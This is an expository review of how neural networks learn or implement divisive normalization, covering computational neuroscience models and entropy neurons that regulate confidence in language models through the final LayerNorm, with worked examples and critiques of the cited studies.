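These networks computed an image's energy without division. Osindero applied the division afterward, multiplying each response by a factor that shrinks as the activity of its pools grows. For one example pair of filters, this made the responses much more independent and removed most of the bow-tie pattern. Training had therefore found pools suitable for normalization, although no network had learned to normalize.

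### A divisor that comes from the derivation

Normalization can also enter a generative model through its equations. *Brain-like variational inference* (Vafaii, Galor and Yates, 2024) describes the iterative Poisson VAE, which replaces a separate encoder network with a group of model neurons that adjust their activity step by step to reduce the VAE loss for the current image. Each neuron has a membrane potential *V_i*, a firing rate *r_i* = exp(*V_i*), and a random spike count *n_i* with mean *r_i*. The decoder adds up the neurons' learned patterns, weighted by their spike counts.

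From these assumptions, Vafaii and colleagues derived the following rule for each step:

$$V_i(t+1)=V_i(t)+L_i-\sum_j W_{ij}\,n_j(t)$$

*L_i* is the linear response of neuron *i*'s pattern to the image, and *W_ij* is the overlap between the patterns of neurons *i* and *j*. The sum subtracts the part of the image that current spikes already explain. Because the rate is the exponential of the potential, subtracting from the potential divides the rate:

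$$r_i(t+1)=r_i(t)\,\frac{e^{L_i}}{\prod_j e^{W_{ij}n_j(t)}}$$

If the overlap with a neighbor is 0.5, each of the neighbor's spikes divides the rate by 1.65, so two spikes divide it by 2.72. Vafaii and colleagues call this a multiplicative form of divisive normalization and note that the standard equation has a sum where theirs has a product. Also unlike in the standard equation, neurons with perpendicular patterns don't directly affect one another, and a negative overlap raises the rate. In the scale-mixture account, even perpendicular filters belong in the pool if they share a scale.

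The suppression also does not remove contrast in the long run. If the image stays the same and a neuron's rate settles, its linear response *L_i* must on average equal the sum that the rule subtracts. Doubling the contrast doubles every *L_i*, so the spike counts must double too. The settled responses therefore grow in proportion to contrast instead of saturating as V1 responses do.

Vafaii and colleagues trained the model on 16-by-16-pixel natural patches, and its 512 neurons learned oriented patterns like those of V1 cells. They then showed it drifting gratings at contrasts of 15, 25, 50 and 100 percent, repeating each 500 times. At higher contrast, responses were larger and began and peaked earlier. The timing differed by about 0.15 of a grating cycle between the lowest and highest contrasts. The plotted responses come from one representative neuron. V1 cells also respond sooner at higher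 contrast, and the model showed this effect even though it was trained only on still images.

The researchers suggest that the earlier responses probably result from normalization. However, the update rule would produce them even without suppression from other neurons. Suppose a neuron starts with a potential of −3 and begins to respond noticeably at 0. If its linear response adds 0.5 per step, it needs six steps to reach 0. Doubling the contrast doubles the linear response, so it needs only three. Repeating the experiment with the overlaps between different neurons set to zero would show how much of the timing difference depends on the divisor.

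Vafaii and colleagues also link normalization to stability. On digits, the Poisson model kept improving as they increased the number of steps per image during training from 4 to 128. A version with Gaussian variables and a ReLU got worse and began to diverge beyond 32 steps. They suspect this happened because it lacks the divisor. But the lack of a divisor can't explain the instability by itself, because a Gaussian version without the ReLU has no divisor either, and it improved up to 64 steps and then leveled off without diverging.

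## Do networks learn to divide when the task calls for it?

For some tasks, theorists have worked out an ideal solution that includes a division. When a network learns such a task, we can compare its answers with the ideal ones and check whether its units divide to produce them. Orhan and Ma (2017), in *Efficient probabilistic inference in generic neural networks trained with non-probabilistic feedback*, trained small ReLU networks on seven tasks, most of which have such a solution. The networks performed almost as well as the ideal solutions, but their hidden units (the units between input and output) only partly resembled normalized neurons.

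### Ideal answers that contain a ratio

Each input in these tasks is the activity of a simulated population of neurons with different preferred values. The spike counts are random, and a gain that changes from trial to trial multiplies the average response of the whole population. A population with a higher gain fires more spikes, which makes it more reliable.

In cue combination, two populations carry information about the same quantity, such as the position of an object that one can both see and hear. If every position is equally likely beforehand, the ideal estimate is

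$$\hat s=\frac{\sum_i \phi_i\,(r_{1i}+r_{2i})}{\sum_i (r_{1i}+r_{2i})}$$

where *r*₁ᵢ and *r*₂ᵢ are the spike counts of the neurons with preferred value φᵢ. If one population fires 12 spikes that average 4 degrees and the other fires 4 spikes that average 8 degrees, the estimate is (48 + 32)/16 = 5 degrees, closer to the more active population. Doubling all the spike counts leaves the estimate at 5. The ratio therefore has degree 0, and a ReLU network without biases cannot compute it.

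The coordinate transformation task, which Beck and colleagues analyzed, is to find an object's position relative to the head from its position on the retina and the position of the eye. The ideal estimate is again a ratio. Its numerator and denominator are both weighted sums of products of two neurons' activities, one from each population. These networks only had to output the position, while Beck's circuits also had to represent the precision of the answer.

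Kalman filtering is the estimation of a quantity that drifts over time, using both new evidence and the previous estimate. In this version, the quantity keeps 90 percent of its value at each step and then changes by a random amount with a variance of 1. Let *K* be the precision of the old estimate and *B* be *K* times the estimate. Orhan and Ma's equations imply that the amounts to carry over to the next step are

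$$\frac{K}{0.81+K}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.9\,B}{0.81+K}$$

These have the form of the normalization equation, with an exponent of 1, a constant of 0.81 and a shared denominator. The precision carried over cannot exceed 1, however good the old estimate was, because the quantity has since moved by an unknown amount.

In the categorization task, the network receives a noisy measurement of an orientation and decides which of two categories it came from. Both categories have the same average orientation, but one is narrow, with standard deviation σ₁, and the other is wide, with standard deviation σ₂. If the measurement is *x* degrees from the average and has precision *K*, the ideal log-odds in favor of the narrow category are

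$$d=\frac12\left[\log\frac{1+\sigma_2^2K}{1+\sigma_1^2K}-\frac{(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)\,K^2x^2}{(1+\sigma_1^2K)(1+\sigma_2^2K)}\right]$$

In the input population, *Kx* is a weighted sum of the spike counts and *K* is proportional to their total. The last term therefore divides the square of that weighted sum by a product of pooled activities, each with a constant added. If σ₁ is 1 and σ₂ is 3, the best place to switch from "narrow" to "wide" is 1.7 degrees from the average when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 2.8 degrees when it is 2. The switch point moves outward because noise can carry a measurement far from the average even when the orientation came from the narrow category.

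### Near-optimal answers from generic units

Each network had 200 hidden ReLU units. For the Kalman filter, which needs memory, these units also fed back to one another. During training, the networks received only the correct value or category as feedback, never a probability or a measure of reliability. Orhan and Ma found that the networks performed near-optimally on all seven tasks. Simpler models that ignored differences in reliability did much worse on tasks where reliability mattered.

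The first layer had to learn for this to work. When its weights and biases stayed random and only the output weights changed, performance was much worse. In cue combination, the error was more than twice that of the ideal observer.

The trained networks also handled gains they had not seen in training. For one test of cue combination, Orhan and Ma used just 50 training examples, in which both populations had a gain of 5 or both had a gain of 25. They then tested every combination of five gains from 5 to 25, and the error was 10.9 percent above the ideal. When they gave the two populations conflicting cues, which had never happened in training, the network correctly gave more weight to the population with the higher gain. It may not have needed to learn anything about unequal gains, because the ideal formula uses only the sum of the two populations' spikes, and a network that adds the spikes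 together automatically weights the cues correctly.

The choice of ReLU units probably helped too. In *The Inevitability of Probability* (Orhan and Ma, 2016), an earlier version of the study, a ReLU network and a network of cosine units both learned to give the same output for two widely separated clusters of points. The ReLU network also gave nearly the same output everywhere else, while the cosine network produced a much more complicated function. This tendency toward constant outputs helps when the correct answer doesn't depend on the gain.

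None of the main experiments tested networks at gains above the highest training gain, where a network that only imitates a ratio should be easiest to detect. Some tests used gains well below the training range. For example, a categorization network trained only at a gain of 1.68 was tested at gains as low as 0.148.

In another version of cue combination, lower reliability flattened the input population's response but left its average activity the same. Dividing by the total activity would not correct for reliability in this version, because the total did not depend on it. The networks were near optimal here too, so they can learn to use whatever feature of the input reveals the reliability.

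Orhan and Ma trained the cue combination and coordinate transformation networks only to produce accurate estimates. To test whether the hidden layers also carried information about uncertainty, they froze each trained layer, connected it and a third input population to a new network, and trained the rest of that network to combine all three sources. The best way to combine them depends on how reliable the first two are together. The combined networks came close to the ideal estimate, so the frozen layers had preserved most of the information about that reliability. The networks may not have learned a special code for uncertainty, since even random combinations of the inputs tend to preserve such information.

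### A constant total without a divisor

If the correct answer doesn't depend on the gain, the hidden units must somehow prevent the gain from changing the output. Orhan and Ma explain how they do it with a simple statistical model. The total input to a typical hidden unit has a Gaussian distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *S*, and the average response after the ReLU is

$$\bar r=m\,\Phi(m/S)+S\,\varphi(m/S),\qquad m=g\mu+\mu_b,\qquad S^2=g^2\sigma^2+\sigma_b^2$$

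Here *g* is the gain, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the input at a gain of 1, and μ_b and σ_b are those of the biases. Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of a standard Gaussian. They searched for the values that keep this average as constant as possible as the gain varies. The best solutions had a negative μ, a positive μ_b and widely varying biases.

For example, let μ = −0.5, σ = 1, μ_b = 1 and σ_b = 2:

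| Gain | Share of units active | Average response of active units | Average response of all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 59% | 2.0 | 1.16 |
| 2.5 | 47% | 2.5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 35% | 6.8 | 2.38 |

As the gain rises, the negative inputs silence more units, while the units that remain active respond more strongly. These two effects nearly cancel between gains of 0.5 and 2.5, so the layer's total activity barely changes. A normalized population also keeps its total activity steady, but this layer does so through subtraction and a threshold. At a gain of 10, the effects no longer cancel and the average activity doubles, whereas division would have held it steady.

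The trained coordinate transformation network matched this description. Most of its input weights were negative, and its biases were positive on average. The total input was almost uncorrelated with the average hidden response (0.09) but strongly correlated with the kurtosis of the hidden responses (0.81), which is high when a few units account for most of the activity.

Individual units in this network don't follow the normalization equation. Raising the gain sharpened their tuning, so each unit responded to a narrower range of positions. A divisor that depends only on the gain would reduce a unit's responses to all positions by the same factor, leaving the shape of its tuning unchanged. Subtraction eliminates the weak responses first, which narrows the tuning. Similar sharpening occurs in motion-sensitive areas of monkey cortex, so the network's sharpening may be realistic.

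In causal inference, where the network judges whether two signals have one source or two, the hidden units behave differently. The ideal log-odds contain ratios here too, but one of the main terms divides a product of two weighted sums by the total activity plus a constant. Doubling the input roughly doubles this ratio, so its degree is close to 1, which ReLU units can handle without biases. The trained network's average bias was close to zero, and its hidden activity grew with the gain. How the ideal solution scales with its input therefore predicts the hidden code better than whether it contains a division.

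Changing the output stage confirms that the sparse code substitutes for a divisor. In one experiment, Orhan and Ma replaced the usual weighted sum of hidden responses with a built-in division:

$$\hat s=\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

When the output could divide, the hidden units before it no longer had to cancel the gain. The input weights were spread roughly evenly around zero instead of being mostly negative, and the hidden units' average response, rather than their sparsity, now reflected reliability.

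However, sparse activity alone doesn't show that a network is subtracting. In networks trained to predict visual responses, Deng and colleagues found that built-in division made activity sparser, while built-in subtraction made it less sparse. Tuning curves and responses at very high gains would distinguish the two mechanisms better.

### Fewer units than circuits that divide

Circuits designed by hand to perform these computations usually need many more neurons. Most include a neuron for each product of two input activities, so the number of neurons grows at least with the square of the number of inputs. For example, multiplying the activity of each neuron in one population of 50 by the activity of each neuron in another population of 50 takes 2,500 neurons.

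Orhan and Ma measured how many hidden units a trained network needs to come within 10 percent of optimal performance (15 percent in visual search) as the number of inputs grows. The table uses the growth rates they reported in the earlier version to show how the number of hidden units needed changes with ten times as many inputs. The last column gives the property of hidden activity that mainly tracked reliability.

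| Task | Increase in hidden units for ten times as many inputs | Main code for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate transformation | 3.6 times | Sparsity |
| Identifying odors in a mixture | 2.2 times | Average response |
| Cue combination | 1.8 times | Sparsity |
| Kalman filtering | 1.6 times | Sparsity |
| Causal inference | 1.5 times | Average response |
| Categorization | No significant change | Sparsity |
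| Visual search | No significant change | Average response |

Circuits based on products would need at least 100 times as many units as the trained networks. Trained networks can use fewer because the ideal solutions usually depend smoothly on just a few weighted sums of the inputs, such as *K* and *B*. A handful of ReLU units can approximate a smooth function of two or three numbers, however many input neurons contribute to them.

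The comparison is somewhat unfair to the hand-designed circuits, because the generic networks for continuous quantities only had to produce one number. The output of a hand-designed circuit is often a population of neurons that encodes both the answer and its uncertainty in the same format as the input, so another circuit can use it directly.

A rule much simpler than the ideal one can also produce near-optimal behavior. If the boundary in the categorization example rose linearly from 1.7 to 2.8 degrees as the noise rose from 0.5 to 2, it would be at 2.06 degrees for a noise of 1, close to the ideal 2.01. Orhan and Ma trained networks on the same sequence of trials as a monkey that had learned a categorization task of this kind. Late in training, a linear rule described the choices of both the monkey and most of the networks better than the ideal formula did. It would be hard to tell from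 accuracy alone whether the monkey or the networks had learned the ratio.

### A recurrent circuit trained to represent uncertainty

Echeveste, Aitchison and colleagues (2020) gave a network a more demanding goal in *Cortical-like dynamics in recurrent circuits optimized for sampling-based probabilistic inference*. The network had to represent every plausible interpretation of an image, with the right probabilities. It did this by sampling: its activity kept changing and spent more time near the more probable interpretations.

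The ideal observer modeled images as a Gaussian scale mixture whose features were striped patterns that differed only in orientation. As in the scaled model of Catoni and colleagues, its average response levels off as contrast rises, while its uncertainty falls.

The network consisted of excitatory and inhibitory cells arranged in a ring by preferred orientation. The membrane potential *u_i* and firing rate *r_i* of each cell follow

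$$\tau_i\frac{du_i}{dt}=-u_i+h_i+\sum_j W_{ij}r_j+\eta_i,\qquad r_i=k\max(0,u_i)^n$$

where *h_i* is the input from the image, the *W_ij* are the connections, and η_i is random noise. Inhibitory cells subtract from the potential, and nothing in the equations divides. But because the exponent *n* is greater than 1, the same change in potential has a larger effect on a cell that is already active. With an exponent of 2, doubling the potential doubles the effect of each additional millivolt on the firing rate. Feedback between cells therefore gets stronger with activity, and inhibition can restrain strong responses more than weak ones.

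Training adjusted only 15 parameters to match more than 6,000 means, variances and covariances of the ideal responses to a single pattern at five contrasts. Because the circuit was symmetric around the ring, learning one orientation was enough to learn them all. Echeveste and colleagues then tested the circuit on 500 new patches, many with several dominant orientations. It matched the ideal means and covariances about as well as it had in training, although its negative correlations were weaker than the ideal ones.

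The average responses showed clear signs of divisive normalization. The network learned this normalization in the sense that its equations contain no division, but its training targets were already normalized, whereas Catoni's encoder learned from images alone. The responses to new patches with two competing orientations are stronger evidence, because training never included such patches and the responses had to follow from connections learned with one orientation at a time.

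The responses became less variable as contrast rose, as the ideal observer requires. The noise entering the network was the same for every image, so the connections between cells must have reduced its effect. Simulated spike counts also became less variable, especially for cells whose preferred orientation matched the image. Recordings from macaque V1 show the same pattern, but the drop is larger.

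### Oscillations and bursts that were not among the targets

The trained network's activity showed two features of V1 that were not among the target values. The cells produced gamma oscillations (rhythms between 20 and 80 cycles per second), and the frequency rose with contrast. When an image appeared, the average firing rate overshot its final level.

Heeger's feedback model also produces an initial burst, but normalization was not enough to explain the overshoot here. When Echeveste and colleagues trained the same architecture to match only the ideal means, its responses varied with the image as required, but they showed no marked overshoots or oscillations, and their variability hardly changed with contrast. Adding the variances to the targets did not bring back the overshoots or oscillations, which appeared only when the network also had to match the covariances.

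Both features make sampling more efficient. Successive samples are useful only if they differ enough from one another, and oscillations move the activity quickly through the range of plausible values. The trained network produced independent samples about ten times as fast as Langevin sampling, a standard method based on a random walk. The overshoot helps any later stage that averages recent activity. Just after an image appears, this average still includes the lower activity from before, and the overshoot compensates for it.

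Training rewarded speed, so these features are less surprising than they would be in a network trained only on the final responses. One term in the training objective penalized slow changes in activity, and the period in which the network had to match its targets initially included image onset. Removing the penalty made no qualitative difference.

The explanation also led to the new prediction that larger changes in a cell's steady response should come with larger overshoots. Echeveste and colleagues checked this in existing recordings from awake macaques. Across 1,280 combinations of cells and stimuli, the size of the change accounted for about a third of the variation in overshoot.

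### Number lines that adjust to their range

"Normalization" sometimes means placing a value relative to its context, which needn't involve pooled activity. Sheahan, Luyckx and colleagues (2021) studied this with a recurrent network, whose code they released as *contextMagnitude*. The network received numbers one at a time and learned to report whether each was larger or smaller than an earlier one.

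Knowing the numbers' range can help with this task when memory of the earlier number is imperfect. Suppose one context uses the numbers from 1 to 10 and another uses 6 to 15. The number 8 is larger than seven of the nine other numbers in the low range but only two of the nine in the high range. Without any memory of the earlier number, "more" is therefore a good guess for 8 in the low range and a bad one in the high range.

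Sheahan and colleagues found that the network's hidden activity arranged the numbers from each context along a separate line. The lines were parallel and aligned in a way that helped the network apply "more" and "less" across contexts. Brain activity in people doing a comparable task had the same arrangement, and the researchers proposed that neural normalization supports this kind of transfer.

Alignment alone does not imply division, because subtracting the middle value of each range completely aligns two ranges of the same width. Ranges of different widths would be a better test. If the network divides by the width, a step from one number to the next should be twice as long in a range half as wide, so both lines should have the same length. Even then, the divisor would be the spread of numbers in a context rather than the activity of other units.

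The input format makes a conventional normalization pool even less likely. Each number has its own input unit, and all the units are activated by the same amount, so larger numbers do not produce stronger input. There is no overall input strength to divide out, and the network can learn a separate weight for every number. Any rescaling would have to come from what the network has learned about the context.

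### Adaptation that designers supply

Neurons also respond less after a period of strong input. Sinz and Bethge found that this adaptation helps remove redundancy, but a network that classifies separate still images has no opportunity to learn it.

Researchers who add adaptation to such networks often write it in themselves. *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* uses a method called intrinsic suppression, in which each unit keeps a running trace *s_t* of its past activity *a_t* and subtracts part of it from its input:

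$$a_t=\max(0,\,b+Wx_t-\beta s_t),\qquad s_t=\alpha s_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)a_{t-1}$$

The researchers fixed α at 0.96 and β at 0.7, following earlier work. *Noisy models of the ventral stream reveal the impact of recurrence* describes a version of CORnet, an image network modeled on the visual pathway, that also subtracts a trace of past activity, with a much smaller β of 0.06 in every layer. In both cases, training could shape the responses that enter the trace, but the researchers chose the mechanism and its constants.

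Under constant input, this subtraction looks just like division. If a unit's drive (*b* + *Wx_t*) stays at 20, its trace eventually equals its response, so the response settles at 20/(1 + 0.7), or about 11.8. A drive of 40 settles at 23.5, which is also 59 percent of its starting value. The difference appears when the input changes. After the unit has adapted to a drive of 20, the trace subtracts 8.2 from whatever comes next:

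| New drive | Response before adaptation | Response just after adaptation to 20 | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 18% |
| 20 | 20 | 11.8 | 59% |
| 40 | 40 | 31.8 | 79% |

A reduction in gain would leave the same share in every row. A larger constant in the normalization equation would, like this subtraction, weaken small responses more than large ones, so only the shape of the full response curve could distinguish the two. The trace can explain why a repeated stimulus evokes a weaker response, but because it belongs to a single unit, it can adjust that unit to its neighbors' activity only if they affect the unit through the network's other connections.

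Some models of the retina rely more on training to produce adaptation. The review *Adaptation in the visual cortex* cites a recurrent network that successfully modeled how retinal neurons adapt to contrast in natural scenes. It proposes extending this approach to the cortex by adding either recurrent connections or divisive normalization that changes over time. Idrees, Manookin and colleagues (2024) instead built the adaptation mechanism into the network, as the title of *Biophysical neural adaptation mechanisms enable artificial neural networks to capture dynamic retinal computation* indicates.

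When a network learns adaptation from recordings, the recorded neurons' adaptation is part of the training signal, much as normalized responses were part of the targets for Echeveste and colleagues. To test whether a task alone can teach adaptation, one could train a recurrent network with no built-in trace of past activity to recognize objects in videos whose contrast changes slowly. A second network could be trained on videos with the order of the contrasts shuffled, which would remove the benefit of remembering them. If only the first network adjusted its gain to recent contrast, the task would have taught it to adapt.

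## How do language models use the final normalization to set their confidence?

Language models perform a final normalization, a division just before their output, and they can learn to control its denominator. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found neurons that do this in the last layer of several models. These neurons change how confident a prediction is, but rarely change which token is ranked most likely.

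### From the last vector to the probabilities

In GPT-2 Small, an early language model that researchers often use for this kind of study, each token's final residual stream vector *x* has 768 entries. The model applies LayerNorm to it one last time and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives every token *t* a score, called its logit:

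$$z_t=\frac{w_t\cdot(x-\mu)}{\sigma}+b_t$$

Here μ and σ are LayerNorm's mean and standard deviation. The vector *w_t* is the token's row of the unembedding matrix multiplied by LayerNorm's gains, and the constant *b_t* comes from LayerNorm's shift. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

All tokens share σ, so doubling it halves every logit, apart from the constants *b_t*. In a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Halving the logits changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, so the order stays the same but the prediction is less confident. The entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread, rises from 1.20 to 1.47 bits. Three equally likely tokens would have the maximum entropy of 1.58 bits.

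Lower confidence can raise or lower the loss, which for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token:

| Actual next token | Loss with the original logits | Loss with halved logits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Second | 1.41 | 1.18 |
| Third | 2.41 | 1.68 |

Halving the logits helps if the model is overconfident, meaning that its most probable token is correct less often than the probability implies. A model is well calibrated if that probability matches how often the token is correct.

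### Neurons that raise the denominator and little else

After LayerNorm subtracts the mean, σ is proportional to the length of the remaining vector. Suppose that vector has a length of 100, and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 50 that has no direct effect on the logits. The length rises to 112, so every logit shrinks by 11 percent. The neuron acts like a mask stimulus in V1, which adds to the normalization pool without contributing to any numerator.

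Stolfo and colleagues credit Katz and Belinkov with first noticing such neurons in GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues with rediscovering them and naming them entropy neurons. The neurons seemed puzzling because their output weights were large but had little direct effect on the logits. Weight decay steadily shrinks weights that don't reduce the loss, so it should have shrunk these weights if they were useless.

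Stolfo and colleagues identified the neurons in the last feed-forward layer by these two properties. The first is the length of a neuron's output vector *w*_out, which is what the neuron adds to the residual stream per unit of activity. The second is the variance, across all tokens, of the cosine between *w*_out and each token's row of the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{LogitVar}(w_{\text{out}})=\operatorname{Var}_t\left(\frac{w_t\cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert w_t\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right)$$

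If this variance is low, the neuron moves all logits by similar amounts. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so such a neuron has little direct effect on the probabilities.

A singular value decomposition of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix gives 768 perpendicular input directions and the strength with which each one affects the logits. These strengths drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction. The remaining dozen or so directions form an effective null space, where a vector can be long without directly changing the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space. For comparison, a random vector would have only about 12.5 percent of its length in the last 12 directions.

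Training must have produced this null space, since a random matrix of the same size wouldn't have one. In a matrix with independent Gaussian entries, the weakest direction would be about 78 percent as strong as the strongest, apart from the one direction that LayerNorm's mean subtraction removes anyway. But the null space may have arisen for a reason unrelated to confidence, and entropy neurons may then have made use of it. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M, a small open model, that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially for the ten or so weakest directions. They suggest that dropout favors redundant representations, which leave some directions unused.

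### Freezing the denominator

To show that the neurons work through LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues ablated them one at a time, replacing each neuron's activity with its average over many tokens. They measured the absolute change in the loss twice, first with σ free to change (the total effect) and then with σ frozen at its original value (the direct effect). They did this for six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons from the same layer of GPT-2 Small, using 25,600 tokens of web text.

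Freezing σ did not significantly change the effect of the random neurons, but it removed much of the effect of the entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction. This is partly expected, because only the normalization and the unembedding come after the last feed-forward layer, so a neuron chosen for its small direct effect can hardly influence the output except through σ. It is more informative that these neurons have a substantial effect at all.

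The researchers found entropy neurons in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. However, LayerNorm's share of their effect varied widely:

| Models | Share of the entropy neurons' effect through the denominator |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 | About 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B, Gemma 2B | About 30–40% |

Results in GPT-2 Medium were also broadly consistent. The mechanism appears in LLaMA2, which uses RMSNorm, so it doesn't depend on subtracting the mean. These neurons are a clear example of a model learning to use its built-in normalization.

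### Do the neurons correct overconfidence?

Stolfo and colleagues believe that entropy neurons improve calibration. They studied neuron 2378, one of the strongest in GPT-2 Small, by preventing its activity from rising above its average. The neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right, but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong. For example, after "Mes," the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy," and the neuron activated and reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B showed the same pattern.

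This pattern alone is weak evidence of calibration. Scaling down all the logits, even by the same factor for every input, raises the loss a little when the most likely token is correct and lowers it more when an unlikely token follows, as the three-token example shows. A neuron that improves calibration should be most active when the model would otherwise be overconfident, and removing it should raise the average loss.

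Repeated text is a better test of when the neurons are active. Some of a transformer's attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. If a text contains "Mr. Smith" and later "Mr.," they promote "Smith." This is usually right, but a different name could follow, so copying can make a model overconfident.

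Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens, each followed by a repeat of itself. During the repeat, the model's loss and entropy fell, and the average activity of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. Keeping entropy neuron 2378 at or below its average from the first occurrence of the passage lowered the entropy by up to a further 70 percent. In ordinary text with repeated sequences of six tokens, the same intervention lowered it by at most 20 percent. Another entropy neuron, 2870, was strongly active only at the start of a repeat, where continued copying is least certain.

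The researchers then disabled the strongest induction head by making it attend only to the first token. This reduced the average activity of neuron 2378 from about 9 to 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average output during repetitions, the neuron's activity fell only to about 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a general sign that text is repeating rather than to the particular token being copied.

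These experiments show that the neuron reduces the model's confidence when caution could be useful, but not that it does so by the right amount. In the artificial passages, the copied token is always correct, so a less confident prediction only raises the loss. The neuron can help only in ordinary text, where repetitions sometimes end. Comparing the model's probabilities with how often its copied predictions are right, with and without the neuron, would test whether the reduction is the right size.

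The models have other ways to adjust confidence. Stolfo and colleagues found token frequency neurons, which change the logits directly to shift the prediction toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. One of them, in Pythia 410M, lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model otherwise tends to overpredict common tokens. Such neurons don't need the denominator, so a model that loses control over σ may still be able to adjust its confidence.

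### Tests on newer models

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) looked for entropy neurons in newer models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They selected neurons with low logit variance and a large share of their output in the null space. In Llama-3-8B, these neurons had smaller weights than other neurons, whereas in GPT-2 they had larger weights. The original argument that entropy neurons must be important relied on their large weights, so it doesn't carry over to every model.

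The researchers tested whether entropy neurons suppress copying by giving the models prompts that contradict facts learned in training. For example, after the prompt "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of", a model could answer "Italy" from the prompt, "France" from training, or something else. The researchers then ablated the entropy neurons and compared the results with those from ablating 100 random sets of other neurons.

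When entropy neurons were ablated in Phi-1.5, 2.5 percent of the answers that had matched neither the prompt nor the model's memory switched to the answer in the prompt, compared with 0.3 percent when random neurons were ablated. Ablating entropy neurons switched 6.2 percent of such answers in Llama-3-8B, 3.3 percent in GPT-2 and 2 percent in Pythia-1.4B. Answers from memory hardly changed, with 0.4 percent switching to the prompt's answer in Phi-1.5. Across all answers, ablating the entropy neurons caused more switches than about 99 percent of the random ablations in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only 91 percent in Mistral and 92.5 percent in Pythia.

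These results provide little evidence about how models control confidence. The models always output their most probable token, and rescaling all logits by the same positive factor can't change which token that is. In a model with RMSNorm and no constants *b_t*, such as Llama, any switch must come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits. One could confirm this by repeating the ablation with the denominator frozen, in which case the switches should remain.

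*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The entropy neurons in the two versions overlapped heavily and had similar weights, so the paper concludes that they can't explain the differences in confidence between the models. But this comparison covers only the output weights. Post-training could change how active the neurons are, or how their effect combines with the rest of the residual stream, without changing those weights.

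The neurons also do not necessarily determine the confidence a model states in words, such as when it says it is 80 percent certain of an answer. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) treats Stolfo and colleagues' findings as evidence about how well output probabilities are calibrated, not about how a model forms a representation of its confidence while answering.

### Removing the division

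If models need to control the denominator, replacing it with a constant should harm them. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced σ in every LayerNorm with its average over many tokens, which leaves only fixed linear operations. They did this in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Replacing every σ at once ruined the models, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and kept training in between. They also penalized differences in standard deviation between the final vectors of different tokens.

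For comparison, they trained other copies of the models for the same number of steps, between 300 and 800, without removing LayerNorm. The average losses on new text from the same collection used for this training were as follows:

| Model | Original | Further training with LayerNorm | Further training without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
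| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, where removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.014 to 0.067. An increase of 0.025 means the probability of the actual next token is about 2.5 percent lower, as a geometric average. On filtered text from another collection, the models without LayerNorm had losses 0.025 to 0.096 higher than the best version of each size. Longer training didn't close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to provide a small but lasting benefit.

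Without the filter, GPT-2 XL's average loss on that collection jumped from 2.44 to 130.2, while the median loss barely changed. Three of the 10,000 samples caused the jump. All three contained tokens or combinations of tokens, such as a tab after a line break, that were missing from the additional training data. LayerNorm normally limits the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, and therefore the size of the logits. With a constant divisor, an unusual input can produce logits of any size, and the loss on single tokens reached the millions. LayerNorm's division protects against this extreme confidence even without entropy neurons.

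Without LayerNorm, the entropy neurons were still present but no longer affected the model's confidence. In GPT-2 Medium, the same three neurons stood out by their weights in all versions of the model. Ablating them together in the original lowered the entropy by just over 3 percent and changed the loss by 0.1 percent. In the version without LayerNorm, ablating them changed neither. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the result was largely to be expected, since a neuron that writes into the null space can hardly affect the output once the divisor is constant. It also shows that large weights and low logit variance alone don't establish that a neuron controls confidence.

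GPT-2 Medium became overconfident without LayerNorm. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034, presumably from 0.019. The paper gives the original error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. The loss of the entropy neurons is consistent with the direction of these changes, but judging by their ablation in the original model, the top three account for only about a quarter of the fall in entropy.

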